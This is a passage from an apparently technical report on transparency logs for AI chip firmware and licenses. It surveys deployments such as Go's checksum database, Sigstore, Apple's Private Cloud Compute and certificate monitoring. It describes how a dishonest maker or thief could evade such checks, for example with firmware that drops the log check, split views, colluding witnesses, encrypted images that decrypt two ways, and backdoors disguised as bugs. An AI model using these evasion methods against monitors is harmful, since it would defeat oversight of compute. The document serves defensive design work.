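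A safer way is a handover update. Suppose the operator plans to replace its log in 2029. It publishes an update containing the new log's name and key, records it in the old log, and has the old witnesses cosign the checkpoint. Chips accept the handover under the old rules and use the new key from then on. If a K7 has been in a warehouse through two such changes, its owner installs both handovers in order. The old logs don't have to be online, since each package contains its own proof.

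An attacker who stole only the log's key couldn't get honest witnesses to cosign a split view, but could get them to cosign an extension of the log and then withhold the new entries. Monitors would see that the log had grown but couldn't download those entries, which would itself be grounds for an alarm.

Losing witnesses is more dangerous, because with a quorum of six out of nine, the loss of a fourth witness would block every new update, including the one that would replace the missing witnesses. Nvidia's certificate for signing one network card's reference values is valid from 2025 to the end of 2039, and some university or company running a witness will probably drop out in that time. The operator should therefore replace each witness soon after it leaves, while at least six of the old ones can still cosign the change.

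Witnesses that leave should destroy their keys. Otherwise, someone could collect six old witness keys over the years and use them, together with the old log's key and the maker's key, to forge a handover for chips that had missed the real one.

The maker could use even a genuine handover to hide later updates, by moving every K7 to a log and nine witnesses that it secretly controlled. The handover itself would still be public, so monitors should give handover entries more attention than any others.

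### Who checks the code that checks the log?

The log check is code, and on most chips the maker can replace it. Suppose K7 firmware version 12 checks the log, and Example Chips secretly signs a version 12b that is identical except that it lacks the check. If version 12 controls what is installed next, it will reject 12b because 12b isn't in the log. But if some earlier code selects the firmware at start-up and checks only signatures, it will load 12b. The chip will then accept further secret updates, because 12b doesn't check the log.

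The most direct solution is to put the check in code that nobody can change. Google expects a production version of its demonstration to do this in mask ROM, memory whose contents the manufacturer fixes when it makes the chip. The team couldn't do this on the USB Armory because the processor came with its ROM already written, a limitation that Google's *USB Armory* calls "an obvious shortcoming". The code that checks the log is instead on the same memory card as the firmware, so anyone who can rewrite the card can replace both.

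ROM code can't be changed, so if researchers found a flaw in the K7's ROM check, the only complete fix would be a new chip. The ROM would also commit the maker to one hash function and one signature scheme for the chip's lifetime, and Flame showed what can happen when an old hash function stays in use too long. Designers could limit this risk by having the ROM check a log proof only for a small loader, which would then check everything else. The loader would rarely change, and most bugs would be in code that the maker could still fix.

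The alternative is to let the maker replace the checking code, but only with a logged version. This works if the chip's current code controls every route by which new firmware can arrive. Version 13 could still drop the check, but Example Chips would have to publish it first. Monitors would get only one chance to notice, because a chip running version 13 would no longer require log entries. Reproducible builds would help a great deal, since a missing check is easier to see in source code than in a finished image. The maker would also have to raise the rollback counter past every signed release that predates the check.

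Chips already in use have a ROM that can't be altered. Gu and colleagues describe how permanent code on the H100 authenticates the firmware of a small security processor, which then authenticates the next processor's firmware, and so on. Nvidia could add a log check to the security processor's firmware but not to the ROM. Anyone who could sign that firmware could make a version without the check, and an owner who wanted that version could help install it.

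Such a check would still restrain a regulator, which can sign policies and licenses but not firmware. The chip would reject an unlogged license, and the regulator would need the maker's help to bypass the check. Adding log checks to existing chips by firmware update would therefore protect owners against a dishonest regulator or anyone who stole its key, but only weakly against a dishonest or compelled maker.

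A remote check can partly compensate for this weakness. If a K7 ran version 12b, its attestation would contain a hash that isn't in the log, so a checker could reject the chip even though the chip had accepted the firmware. However, the owner would have to let the chip send the attestation. Physical attacks on the boot process can also defeat an on-chip check, however carefully designers place it.

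### Waiting before an update takes effect

Even a perfect on-chip check lets a chip run an update seconds after it is logged. If the update leaks data, monitors may identify it only after the data has leaked. A waiting period would give them time to examine the update before the chip runs it.

The chip could enforce the wait without a clock of its own by using the times in the cosignatures. The package would contain two checkpoints and a consistency proof between them. The first covers the new entry and dates from soon after it was logged, and the second is more recent. Let t₁ be the latest time in the first checkpoint's six cosignatures, t₂ the earliest time in the second's, and W the required wait. The chip accepts the update only if

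t₂ − t₁ ≥ W.

If at least one of the six witnesses on the first checkpoint is honest, t₁ is no earlier than the time the entry was logged, because an honest witness can't have cosigned that checkpoint before the entry was in the log. A single honest witness on the second checkpoint keeps t₂ from being in the future. To fake the wait, an operator would need six dishonest witnesses on one of the checkpoints. It could create a split view with only three dishonest witnesses, and then monitors wouldn't see the entry however long the chip waited. The second checkpoint and the consistency proof would add about 1.2 kilobytes with Ed25519.

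Waiting also creates a security risk, because attackers can find a flaw by comparing the published fix with the old firmware. With a 14-day wait, they would have two weeks to attack chips that couldn't yet install the fix. The maker could log only the image's hash at first and publish the image later, but then nobody could examine it during the wait.

The conflict is sharper for emergencies. Dalrymple wanted authorities to be able to change policies about every ten minutes, and a 14-day wait is 2,016 times as long. One compromise is to set different waits for different updates:

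| Update | Possible wait | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| New log key or witness list | 60 days | It could make later updates invisible |
| Ordinary firmware or policy | 14 days | Monitors need time to rebuild or test it |
| Urgent security fix | 1 day | Attackers can learn about the flaw from the fix |
| Emergency restriction | None, but it expires after 3 days | The danger may be immediate |

These numbers are only illustrations. The main risk is that a dishonest signer would label everything urgent. A covert back door could go out as a security fix with a one-day wait, so monitors would have to check security fixes first. Emergency restrictions should not be able to change firmware or keys, or to loosen any rule. A chip can enforce this if these restrictions can only lower numerical limits, such as the number of chips that may work together, or stop the chip. It can't reliably judge whether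 an arbitrary new program is stricter than the old one.

A regulator might also renew a three-day restriction indefinitely. To prevent this, the chip could accept at most five such restrictions in any 90 days. Those 15 days would just cover the 14-day wait for an ordinary policy logged at the start of the emergency. A hostile regulator could still stop a company's chips for 15 days every quarter, but the public would see it. Somebody would have to carry these orders to an air-gapped chip, so for isolated data centers the regulator's fastest tool would still be declining to renew a short-term license.

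A waiting period also needs some way to act on what monitors find, since a log can't cancel a bad update and an owner can't put off installing it forever. If monitors find a back door on day 10 of a 14-day wait and the owner's license expires on day 15, the owner has five days to get either a clean version or an extension.

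## Where is logged software already required, and how well has that worked?

Some products already refuse unlogged software, though no AI chip is known to refuse unlogged updates. Go, a programming language developed at Google, has a download tool that checks code against a public log. iPhones make a similar check before they send data to Apple's AI servers. Other logs exist, but nothing blocks software that is missing from them.

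### The Go checksum database

Go programs usually include modules, packages of code that other people publish on sites such as GitHub. The go command, which downloads and builds them, keeps a hash of each module in a local file and rejects later downloads that don't match. It originally had nothing to compare the first download with, so an attacker who broke into GitHub could give altered code to every new user of a module. Cox and Valsorda (2019) proposed a public log of hashes for all public modules. They defined a correct download as "the same code everyone else downloads". Module authors therefore don't need signing keys, and even they can't change a version after its release.

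Google's Go team runs the log. Suppose a developer adds version 1.5.2 of a module called quote. The go command then:

1. requests the module's entry from the log. If nobody has asked for this version before, the server downloads the module and logs its hash before replying.
2. checks that the entry is in the log, and that the log is consistent with the last checkpoint stored on the developer's computer.
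3. compares the logged hash with the hash of the code it has downloaded.

If the server provides no entry, the download fails. Cox and Valsorda insisted on this because an attacker could otherwise block the connection to the log and make any code look genuine. Developers can exempt their private modules or turn off the check entirely.

They also considered having three or five organizations run separate servers, with the go command accepting a hash if a majority agreed. They rejected this because it cost more and because someone who secretly took over a majority of the servers could use them very selectively without being detected. With a log, the attacker has to either put the bad hash where auditors can find it or show the victim a private version of the log from then on.

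Tiles make the second option harder. A log that computes proofs on request could show one victim only checkpoints with an even number of entries and everyone else only checkpoints with an odd number, then recognize the victim by its later requests. A request for a whole tile doesn't reveal which checkpoint the reader has. Tiles would also make it harder for a regulator to recognize the monitors of a chip log and show them a cleaner history.

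The 2019 design relies on outside auditors and on the checkpoints developers' computers store, and doesn't require witness cosignatures. One auditor, Source Spotter, has been checking since 2020 that the log never gives two hashes for the same version. According to Source Spotter's *Checksum Database Auditor*, anyone can upload a checkpoint and learn whether it is consistent with the others the auditor has seen, which is a simple form of gossip. Source Spotter publishes any inconsistent checkpoint as evidence.

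#### Rebuilding Go's own tools

The log also covers Go's toolchains, the compilers and other programs that the go command sometimes downloads and runs automatically. A back door in one of these could infect everything a developer builds. The toolchains have been reproducible since version 1.21. agwa.name's *I'm Independently Verifying Go's Reproducible Builds* (2025) reports that Source Spotter had rebuilt all 2,672 toolchains released since then and matched every one.

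The macOS toolchains contain Google's signature, which nobody else can reproduce, so Source Spotter strips it before comparing the files. Google also accidentally built one release with the wrong processor setting, and Source Spotter had to use the same setting to get matching files. Another toolchain, with an invalid version number, got into the log by mistake and can't be removed.

The source code was a less obvious problem, because the archives that Source Spotter builds from aren't in the log. Google could give this one auditor a copy with the same back door as the toolchain, and the rebuild would succeed. Source Spotter therefore publishes the hash of every archive it uses so that others can compare it with theirs. A chip log could prevent this trick by including a hash of the source in each firmware entry.

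#### Flaws in the checks

The hash tree has held up, but the code that checks it has had security flaws. In May 2026, OSV's *GO-2026-4984* (2026) recorded one that let a malicious proxy (proxies are servers that pass on copies of modules) bypass the check and deliver altered toolchains. Go fixed it in versions 1.25.10 and 1.26.3. In August, Aqua Security's *CVE-2026-56864* (2026) described another that let a malicious log server and proxy, working together, deliver code that wasn't in the log. Red Hat's *Bug 2515830 (CVE-2026-56865)* (2026) listed a third, in the library that verifies tiles.

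These flaws were found about seven years after the proposal, in open-source code from a team that specializes in this kind of work. Go's developers could fix them with a normal release. If the same flaws were in the unchangeable ROM of three million chips, the maker would have to replace the chips. This is a strong argument for keeping any ROM check very small.

The check also can't recognize malware that everybody receives. In *Go Supply Chain Attack*, Boychenko (2025) exposed a malicious imitation of BoltDB, a database module that 8,367 other packages depend on. The fake had a nearly identical name and contained a back door, and Google's module mirror served it for about three years. Everyone who requested the fake by name got the same file, so it passed the check.

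According to its FAQ, Go's module mirror doesn't keep every module forever, although the hashes stay in the log. If a chip log worked this way, an investigator could confirm that version 12 of the firmware had existed but might have no copy to examine. The log's rules should require makers to keep every logged firmware image available.

### Sigstore and Rekor

The open-source project Sigstore lets developers sign software with an existing identity, such as a code repository's, so they don't have to guard a private key for years. Its public log, Rekor, records each signing. *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (Trail of Bits, 2025) explains that an entry identifies the repository and the automated process that built the package.

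PyPI and npm, the main public registries for Python and JavaScript packages, accept signed statements of this kind. The registries call them attestations, but they describe how a package was built, whereas a chip's attestation describes what the chip is running. Maintainers choose whether to publish these statements, so a package without a Rekor entry may be malicious or may just come from a maintainer who never opted in. A user who refused every package without an entry would lose many legitimate ones. A chip maker has an easier job because it controls every release and can log all of them from the start.

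Sigstore runs Rekor itself. The second version of the log uses tiles, and Trail of Bits adapted Sigstore's monitoring program to work with it. The program checks that old entries haven't changed and looks for unexpected uses of a maintainer's identity. If a thief used that identity to upload a package, the program would warn the maintainer but wouldn't stop the package from being published. It is unclear whether outside witnesses cosign Rekor's checkpoints.

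Sigstore also has a tool for signing AI models. It hashes a model's files, signs the list of hashes and can record the signature in Rekor. Anyone who downloads the model can then check that nobody has swapped its files. It is unclear how many published models have a Rekor entry, and an entry would contain no information about the firmware of the chips that run the model.

In July 2026, OSV's *GO-2026-5952* (2026) recorded a flaw in one of Sigstore's verification libraries. Users could require entries in several logs to protect against a dishonest one, but a single compromised log could satisfy the requirement. A chip that counts witness cosignatures needs protection against the same kind of failure, so testers should try to get one witness counted six times.

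### Google's logs for Pixel phones and Android apps

The Pixel log is closer to firmware. Google's *Pixel Binary Transparency* (2023) presented it as a protection that would work even if someone stole the key that signs the phones' software. Google adds an entry for each factory image of the Pixel 6 and later models. Each entry contains a line of text identifying the build and a hash covering the operating system.

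When Google logs an image, it claims only that the image is an official one for a certain phone. Google also says that it audits the code before logging it, so owners can trust that a logged image has passed the audit. But the log entry contains no evidence of an audit, and an outsider couldn't disprove that one took place.

Owners have to check the log themselves, because the phone doesn't do it. Google's *Pixel Binary Transparency Technical Details Page* tells them to connect the phone to a computer, copy the two values from the phone and run a program that prints "OK" or "FAILURE". In this version of the check, the phone's own software supplies the hash, so a malicious system could supply the hash of a genuine image. Google has a longer procedure for people who want more certainty. Few owners will try either, and a secret image sent to one phone would probably go unnoticed unless its owner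 was already suspicious.

Google treats the consistency proof as optional for owners, saying that third parties continually check the log, but it doesn't name them. It has published a program that lets anyone act as a witness, but the basic check for owners doesn't require a cosignature.

In May 2026 Google extended the idea to its Android apps and to Mainline modules, which are parts of the operating system that Google updates separately. Each app entry contains the file's hash, the hash type, the app's name and its version number. Google plans to connect the app log to a public network of witnesses but had not done so when it described the log.

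By the end of September, Google had already archived the first app log, at 1,797,152 entries, and started another that uses tiles, a new key and a different signature scheme. The list of entries had outgrown a 200-mebibyte limit on single files, so Google split the archived copy in two. Google rebuilt the Mainline log at the same time.

Google published the old app log's final size and root hash, so readers can still detect changes to it. Replacing the key was easy because people run the check on computers and can download a new version of the program. A chip in an isolated data center would need a handover update. The designers of a chip log should plan for the first handover within months, because early mistakes are likely.

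It is unclear whether any of these logs has ever exposed a rogue image or app.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple has come closest to what a chip log would need. Its Private Cloud Compute handles AI requests that are too demanding for a phone. Apple logs measurements (hashes) of all the code that runs on the servers. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes the rule that the user's device enforces:

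1. The device asks for servers and receives a small group of candidates, each with an attestation and a public key.
2. It checks each server's certificate and compares the attested software with the releases in the log.
3. It encrypts the request so that only the servers that passed can read it.

Apple could still start a server with unlogged software, but the server couldn't read any requests it received. *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of users in the hundreds of millions, so requiring logged software can work on a very large scale.

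Apple also tries to prevent attackers from steering a particular person's requests to a server they have compromised. An outside company relays each request so that Apple doesn't see the user's internet address, and the credential that authorizes the request doesn't identify the user. Chip owners could similarly download firmware through an independent relay. The maker wouldn't know which customer was asking, so it would find it harder to prepare a special copy for one of them. This method wouldn't work for licenses, since each one names a chip.

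Researchers can't always examine a release before it handles users' data. Apple promises to publish each software image within 90 days of logging it, or once the relevant updates are available, if that is sooner. In the meantime, devices accept the release because its measurements are in the log. If a chip maker had 90 days to publish an image and chips waited 14 days before running it, they could run it for up to 76 days before researchers could examine it.

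Apple gives researchers an unusual amount of help with inspecting the published images. Its *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* introduced tools that list the releases, check that the log is consistent, download the software and run it on a Mac. Apple has also released part of the source code. It pays up to $100,000 to anyone who can run unattested code on its servers, and up to $1 million for the most serious attacks. Its announcements do not mention outside witnesses, so users of the tools would have to compare checkpoints among themselves to find a split view.

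Everyone also has to trust the hardware. In a talk summarized in AI Engineer's *The Unofficial Guide to Apple’s Private Cloud Compute* (2025), Jonathan Mortensen, who is building a similar service, pointed out that Apple controls the supply chain and gives the servers their identities. If Apple generated the identity keys carelessly, somebody could forge the attestations, and the log would not help.

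#### What the 2026 study tested

Dittmar and colleagues, at two German universities and a Spanish institute, examined the system from the user's side. They switched off the security protections on a Mac mini to watch Apple's programs exchange data, then confirmed that the system worked the same way on a special research iPhone. The devices followed the protocol Apple had published.

The researchers then tampered with the credentials. Each device holds a long-lived token that shows it may use the service. The device exchanges this token for batches of one-time tokens, each of which should authorize a single request. According to Apple's documentation, the service checks that the one-time token came from the long-lived one.

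- Tokens copied from a different Mac worked, even when the two kinds came from different machines, so the service wasn't making that check.
- A one-time token worked between two and five times before the service rejected it.
- The servers accepted a long-lived token after the researchers had overwritten its signature with zeros. Apple's published source code includes a check of that signature.

Apple thanked the researchers and clarified its documentation but left the protocol and the checks unchanged.

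These findings are about who may use the service. The study did not test whether a device would refuse a server running unlogged software, so it doesn't show whether Apple's main promise holds. Apple's reward for running unattested code encourages people to test the server side, but an independent test of the refusal itself would be more useful to anyone planning a chip log.

The missing signature check is still a warning, because anyone who read the source would conclude that the live servers checked the signature, and they didn't. Dittmar and colleagues think that the check exists but isn't switched on. They also note that outsiders can't reproduce Apple's builds to see whether the software matches the source. A setting might explain the missing check. The document tracker ConductAtlas lists a chapter of Apple's security guide about properties that can change while a server is running.

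#### Expansion to Nvidia's chips

Apple's June 2026 announcement about Google's data centers and Nvidia's GPUs is more specific about firmware than its promise to publish all binaries. Apple said it would apply its transparency rules to every component, "from firmware through the host and guest OS stacks to application code". Taken literally, this includes the GPUs' firmware, though the announcement doesn't name it. The protections were to arrive gradually over the summer.

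A chip log could use two more ideas from the announcement. Apple keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google hardware in the service, so an unregistered machine shouldn't be able to join. And if a compromised component could leak users' data, its attestation has to rest on at least two roots of trust from independent companies. On an AI chip's circuit board, a security processor from a second company could confirm which firmware the chip had loaded, so the chip's maker couldn't fake an attestation by itself.

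The flyingpenguin blog post *Apple WWDC Announces Privacy Leap Off a Cliff* objects that these servers lack Apple's own security processor and that the software still has no reproducible build. The second objection is stronger, for the reason Dittmar and colleagues give.

### Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp

On April 29, 2025, Meta announced Private Processing, which is meant to offer AI features for WhatsApp messages without letting Meta read them. Mortensen considered the approach essentially identical to Apple's. The software runs in confidential virtual machines, which are sealed off from the rest of the server, and the user's app is supposed to check a server's attestation against a log before connecting.

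The main difference is that Meta names a third-party log for the virtual machine images, according to sysdesign-wiki, a collection of engineering summaries. Meta can't rewrite that log or present a split view unless the third party cooperates or loses control of its key. A court order would have to reach both companies. But the third party could create a split view by itself, and it is unclear whether anyone cosigns its checkpoints.

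This system's known weakness is in the attestation. The flyingpenguin post reports that auditors from Trail of Bits rated eight problems as high severity, and that each one let a server pass attestation with an incomplete measurement. Suppose a K7, the imaginary AI chip, measures its firmware at start-up and then loads a settings file that it doesn't measure. Its attestation will match the log even if the file switches off the license check, and better witnesses or a better log wouldn't prevent this.

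### Which features carry over to AI chips?

| Deployment | What is logged | Who runs the log | Who checks | Are unlogged items refused? | Outside witnesses | Known problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | Hashes of public modules and Go's toolchains | Google | The developer's go command | Yes, unless the developer opts out | Independent auditors, but no required cosignatures | Flaws in the checking code |
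| Sigstore | Signatures and the identities behind them | Sigstore | Users' tools and monitors | Only if the user insists on an entry | Unclear | One bad log could satisfy a rule requiring several |
| Pixel images and Google's Android apps | Hashes and version details | Google | The owner, by hand | No | Unnamed third parties for Pixel; a witness network planned for apps | First app log replaced within months |
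| Apple | Measurements of all server code | Apple | The user's device | Yes, the server gets no data | None announced | A published check was inactive; builds can't be reproduced |
| Meta | Virtual machine images | A third party | The user's app | Yes, by design | Unclear, though the log itself is outside Meta | Attestation reportedly left things out |

Chip designers could adopt several of these features almost unchanged: Go's reproducible builds and its rule that a missing log entry stops the installation, Apple's hardware ledger, and Meta's outside log operator. The relationship between the people involved would be harder to copy.

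With Go and Apple, the check runs on a device that belongs to the person it protects. A developer who turns off Go's check mostly endangers their own programs, so Go can safely offer that option. An iPhone's owner has no reason to help an unlogged server read their messages. An AI chip can't let its owner turn off the check, because an owner who stood to gain from a secret update would do so.

Apple's penalty, which is to send a server no requests, also wouldn't work on a data center owner who wants to train a forbidden model, because that owner already has the data and doesn't need outside requests. A remote check could still matter if the owner rented its chips to customers who insisted on logged firmware, or if a treaty required regular attestations.

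The owner and the regulator may also distrust the maker. Apple has a similar problem, because it writes the software on both the phone and the servers. If a government forced Apple to weaken the phone's check, the server log wouldn't show the change. Dittmar and colleagues could at least take the phone's software apart and watch it work. The owner of a K7 and the regulator would both need similar access to the code that checks the log. The log entries alone wouldn't give them that access, and a maker might resist giving it because it would also help people who want to break the chip's security.

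## Who reads a transparency log, and what do they miss?

A malicious update can go unnoticed in a public log for years if nobody reads or understands its entry. The best evidence on how often readers miss things comes from website certificates, which people have monitored for more than a decade.

### Two certificate cases

On September 14, 2015, a certificate authority owned by Symantec prepared a certificate for google.com that Google hadn't requested. Four days later, *Improved Digital Certificate Security* (Somogyi and Eijdenberg, 2015) announced that Google had found it in the logs. It was an Extended Validation certificate, a type that involves extra identity checks, and Chrome had required authorities to log that type since January.

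Symantec admitted that it had issued 23 test certificates without the knowledge of the domains' owners. *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (Sleevi, 2015) reports that Google then found several more questionable certificates within minutes, using only the logs. Symantec audited again and found 164 more certificates covering 76 domains, plus 2,458 for domains that nobody had ever registered. Google could check Symantec's account of its mistakes, which the investigators of DigiNotar couldn't do. But Symantec didn't yet have to log its ordinary certificates, so Google ordered it to log all its certificates from June 2016.

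Google was in an unusually strong position because it owned the name on the certificate, ran some of the logs, and made a browser that could reject Symantec's certificates. The owner of a few thousand AI chips would have an interest in its own chips but none of Google's other advantages.

The second case went much worse. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, runs a public service at 1.1.1.1 that looks up website addresses. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) reports that Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1 without permission between February 2024 and August 2025. All twelve went into public logs. The first public report in Cloudflare's timeline appeared on the discussion site Hacker News on September 1, 2025, 561 days after Fina issued the first certificate.

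Fina had revoked nine of them by then, five within 33 minutes of issuing them. Two days later, *Incident Report* (Zhang, 2025) publicly reported that three were still valid, the oldest from May. Fina said that it had issued the certificates during internal tests in which someone entered the wrong address, and that it had destroyed the private keys. Cloudflare couldn't verify this but found no sign that anyone had misused the certificates. Chrome, Firefox and Safari don't trust Fina by default, but Microsoft's list of trusted authorities included it.

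Cloudflare runs certificate logs and a monitoring service for its customers, so it should have been among the first to notice. It gave three reasons for its failure:

- Its alert system didn't cover certificates for numerical addresses such as 1.1.1.1.
- It had so many certificates, and so little filtering, that its staff couldn't review the alerts by hand.
- Because the alerts were so noisy, it hadn't switched them on for all of its own domains.

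Outsiders then reported the problem to Cloudflare twice through its program for security flaws, but its staff misjudged both reports. The right team learned of the problem from a public mailing list, about 30 hours after the first report.

Even this late discovery took some luck. Most software that connects to 1.1.1.1 doesn't require certificates to be logged, so a deliberate attacker could have kept these out of the logs. *The Certificate Transparency Visibility Gap* (Ristic, 2026) points out that the certificate industry's baseline rules still don't require logging. If chips refused unlogged updates, an attacker would have to log a malicious update, but it could still go unnoticed if nobody read the log.

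### How reliable are the monitors?

Most website owners can't read the certificate logs themselves. Li, Lin and colleagues (2019), in *Certificate Transparency in the Wild*, calculated that a monitor would have to download at least 5 million records, or 28 gigabytes, every day. Owners use search services that read the logs for them. In October 2018 the researchers asked five of these for all the valid certificates of the 1,000 most popular websites. Nobody had a complete list to compare the answers with, so the researchers combined the results of all five.

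None of the services returned all the certificates. Censys, the best, missed 12.6 percent, and Google's missed 52.3 percent. For less popular sites, ranked between 500,000 and one million, Censys missed only 0.2 percent and Google's service 6.7 percent. Some of the gaps came from backlogs, and one service had left records unprocessed for over a year.

At least one of these figures is doubtful. In a discussion begun by Kimura (2023), *Reliability of Monitors*, Andrew Ayer, founder of the monitoring company SSLMate, disputed the finding that his service had missed 47.1 percent. He said that the researchers had read only the first page of multi-page results and had counted duplicates that his service omits on purpose. He also said that they couldn't name one certificate that browsers would accept and that his service had actually missed.

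A smaller test in the same study provides stronger evidence, because the researchers used 102 certificates they had obtained for their own domains and so knew what each service should find. Four services, including SSLMate's, found all 102 within eight hours. Facebook's service was still missing 21 about four weeks later.

A later study, *Certificate Transparency Revisited* (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2024), compared six services over 52 days in early 2020 and identified 14 possible flaws. One service treated uppercase and lowercase letters as different, although browsers don't. An attacker could have obtained a certificate for "wWw.ExAmPlE.cOm", and the site's owner would have missed it if they searched that service in lowercase. A dishonest chip maker could try the same trick by logging an image for the "k7" instead of the K7, the imaginary AI chip. The log could prevent this by accepting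 only model names from a fixed list.

These measurements are old and may not reflect how the services perform today. Monitoring may get easier. *Server Monitoring of Merkle Tree Certificates* (McMillion, 2026) proposes a system for monitoring a new type of certificate, where the owner's work grows only with the logarithm of the number of certificates issued.

Chip owners could read their log without a search service. At 12 million licenses a year, the log would grow by about 33,000 entries a day, less than 1 percent of what Li and colleagues' monitor had to download. Firmware and ordinary policies might add only a few dozen entries a year.

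Owners and the public could also test their monitors. Li and colleagues suggest that authorities regularly issue certificates for test domains to see whether monitors find them. The operator of a chip log could publish an entry with an obvious fault, such as a second image for version 3 of an imaginary model, and time how long monitors take to report it. These entries must never work on a real chip, since Symantec and Fina both blamed tests for their unauthorized certificates.

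### Too many alerts, or nobody watching

Cloudflare's customers had the same trouble with noise as Cloudflare. The company had switched on monitoring for more than 650,000 domains and emailed owners about every new certificate, including those Cloudflare had ordered for them. *Certificate Transparency Monitoring is now generally available* (Yang and Nakarikanti) quotes a customer who had stopped reading the emails and turned the feature off. According to Cloudflare's *Changelog* (2026), the company began filtering out its own certificates in August 2026.

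For this filter, Cloudflare records a hash of each certificate's public key before ordering the certificate. When a certificate appears in a log, the alert system hashes its key and looks for a match. If it finds one, Cloudflare ordered the certificate, so the owner gets no email.

A company that owns 10,000 K7s would see about 40,000 licenses a year for its chips, nearly all routine. It could record the number of each license request before sending it, then look only at licenses that don't match a request. This filter would miss licenses that a thief requested through the company's own ordering system. Checking for unusually short allowances or jumps in license IDs would catch some of those.

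Software publishers seem to do less monitoring than website owners. It is unclear how many of them watch their own entries in Rekor, the log that records signatures made with Sigstore. *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (Kalu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 17 security practitioners, most of whose organizations used Sigstore. Eight used Rekor, three of them only in a pilot. The interviewees said very little about monitoring or witnesses. They were experts, some recruited through the organizers of a software conference, so ordinary publishers probably pay even less attention.

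The tools were also unfinished. *Sigstore Transparency Log Monitoring*, a request for funding from an open-source security foundation, reported no known monitor that compared Rekor with Sigstore's separate log of certificates. In December 2025, Trail of Bits was still preparing Rekor's monitoring program for production use. A service that would email publishers about new entries was only a possible next step.

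Publishers who do watch need a rule for what counts as suspicious, and simple rules can produce many false alarms. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) tested a rule that raises an alert whenever the identity behind a signature changes. The rule raised at least one alert for 75.8 percent of packages with two or more releases signed the way Sigstore does it, mainly because the identity includes the code branch or version tag name, which often changes with a normal release. A chip maker could avoid these false alarms by signing every release with the same few keys.

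### What can a monitor learn from an entry?

A monitor can spot an unexpected entry more easily than it can tell that an expected one is malicious. Suppose Example Chips, the maker of the K7, releases firmware version 14 to every owner, and the firmware contains a hidden routine that copies out customers' data. The log entry looks normal, and everyone gets the same file. Whether a monitor can find the routine depends on how much the maker publishes.

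| What the monitor has | What it can learn about version 14 | Why it might miss the routine |
|---|---|---|
| Hash only | That the release exists, and whether a customer's copy matches it | It sees none of the code |
| Encrypted binary | Also the file's size, and how the size has changed | It still can't read the code |
| Binary | What the code does, after slow analysis | The routine may be a tiny part of a large file without names or comments |
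| Source code | How the maker says the firmware works | The maker may have built the image from different source |
| Source code with a reproducible build | That the image came from this source | The routine may look like an ordinary bug, or the compiler may have added it |

A binary is the file of machine instructions that the chip runs. Engineers analyze it with tools that turn the instructions back into something like source code, but without the original names and explanatory comments. They can save time by comparing the binary with the previous version and examining only the parts that changed.

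Makers sometimes encrypt firmware to protect trade secrets or make flaws harder to find. Encryption prevents this comparison and can also let one logged file do two different things. With some common encryption methods, including AES-GCM, a person who chooses two keys can construct a file that decrypts properly with either key, but to different contents. Example Chips could give one customer's chips the second key. To prevent this, the entry should also include the hash of the decrypted image, and the chip should check that hash before running the image.

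A reproducible build lets a monitor confirm that the image came from the published source, but most builds don't produce identical files every time. A compiler, the program that turns source code into machine instructions, may insert the current time or a folder name, and some tools process files in an unpredictable order. Two untampered builds of version 14 from the same source would then have different hashes, and an outsider couldn't easily tell a harmless difference from the hidden routine.

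To make the build reproducible, Example Chips would have to publish the exact versions of its tools, set the build time to a constant and always process the files in the same order. It would also have to let outsiders use the compiler, which may be a private tool for one of the chip's small internal processors. If that compiler secretly added the routine, everyone who used it would reproduce the same malicious image. Monitors could look for this by analyzing the compiler or building it from source with a different compiler.

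Monitors seem unable to run the more informative checks on most AI chip firmware. Nvidia publishes signed reference values for its data center GPUs, so a monitor can at least compare hashes. Anyone who downloads Nvidia's driver also gets some of the GPU firmware, but it is unclear how much of the firmware is encrypted. It is also unclear whether any maker of leading AI chips publishes its complete firmware source or a way to reproduce the build.

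#### Could AI models read the binaries?

An AI model could compare each new firmware image with the last one, explain every change and check the explanation against the maker's release notes. That would help most with binaries, which a human expert might need weeks to analyze. It is unclear how well current models do this with AI chip firmware.

A useful test would give a model many pairs of successive firmware images, some containing a hidden back door, and count the back doors it finds and its false alarms. Some of the back doors should look like ordinary programming mistakes. The people who hide them should also be able to try them against the same model first, since a dishonest maker could do that before a release.

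### Confidential review with a public result

A maker that won't publish its source code could still show it to an outside reviewer. In 2023, the Open Compute Project, an industry group that develops shared designs for data center hardware, started a program for this called S.A.F.E. (Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement). The group's *OCP S.A.F.E. Program* includes GPUs among the devices whose firmware needs this kind of assurance. According to Microsoft, reviewers look at where the firmware's code came from and whether the maker followed secure development practices.

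A guide from NCC Group, one of the review firms, describes the process:

1. The reviewer examines the product and gives the maker a detailed report of any problems.
2. The maker fixes them, and the reviewer tests the product again.
3. If the maker asks for it, the reviewer writes a short report for the public.
4. The maker can claim the program's endorsement for that product and firmware only if the short report is in the project's public repository.

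The detailed report stays confidential. IOActive's *OCP S.A.F.E. Cybersecurity Services* (2026) says the firm digitally signs the short report, so readers can check who wrote it.

One of these reviews, by NCC Group, found 26 vulnerabilities in the firmware of Caliptra, an open-source security component that makers can build into data center chips. Caliptra's developers dealt with them before the report came out. Until recently, the program had no detailed requirements for makers to design toward. Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture* reports that the project added such requirements for specific types of device in January 2026. It is unclear which AI chips have a published review.

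The main weakness of a chip log is that the maker controls publication. If a reviewer found a problem that Example Chips refused to fix, the company could choose not to ask for a public report. Outsiders couldn't tell whether a review had taken place. The log's rules could require the maker to record each review when it starts, with the reviewer's name and a deadline, so that outsiders could see when a report was missing.

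The report could also confirm that the confidential source produces the firmware in the log. Example Chips could let the reviewer build version 14 from that source on the reviewer's own computers and sign a statement that the result has the logged hash. Outsiders would have to trust the reviewer, but they would no longer depend only on the maker. If two reviewers from rival countries made the same statement, the maker couldn't deceive outsiders through a secret agreement with just one of them. Each new version would need another review, though a reviewer who already knew version 13 could concentrate on the changes.

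### Blame and prevention

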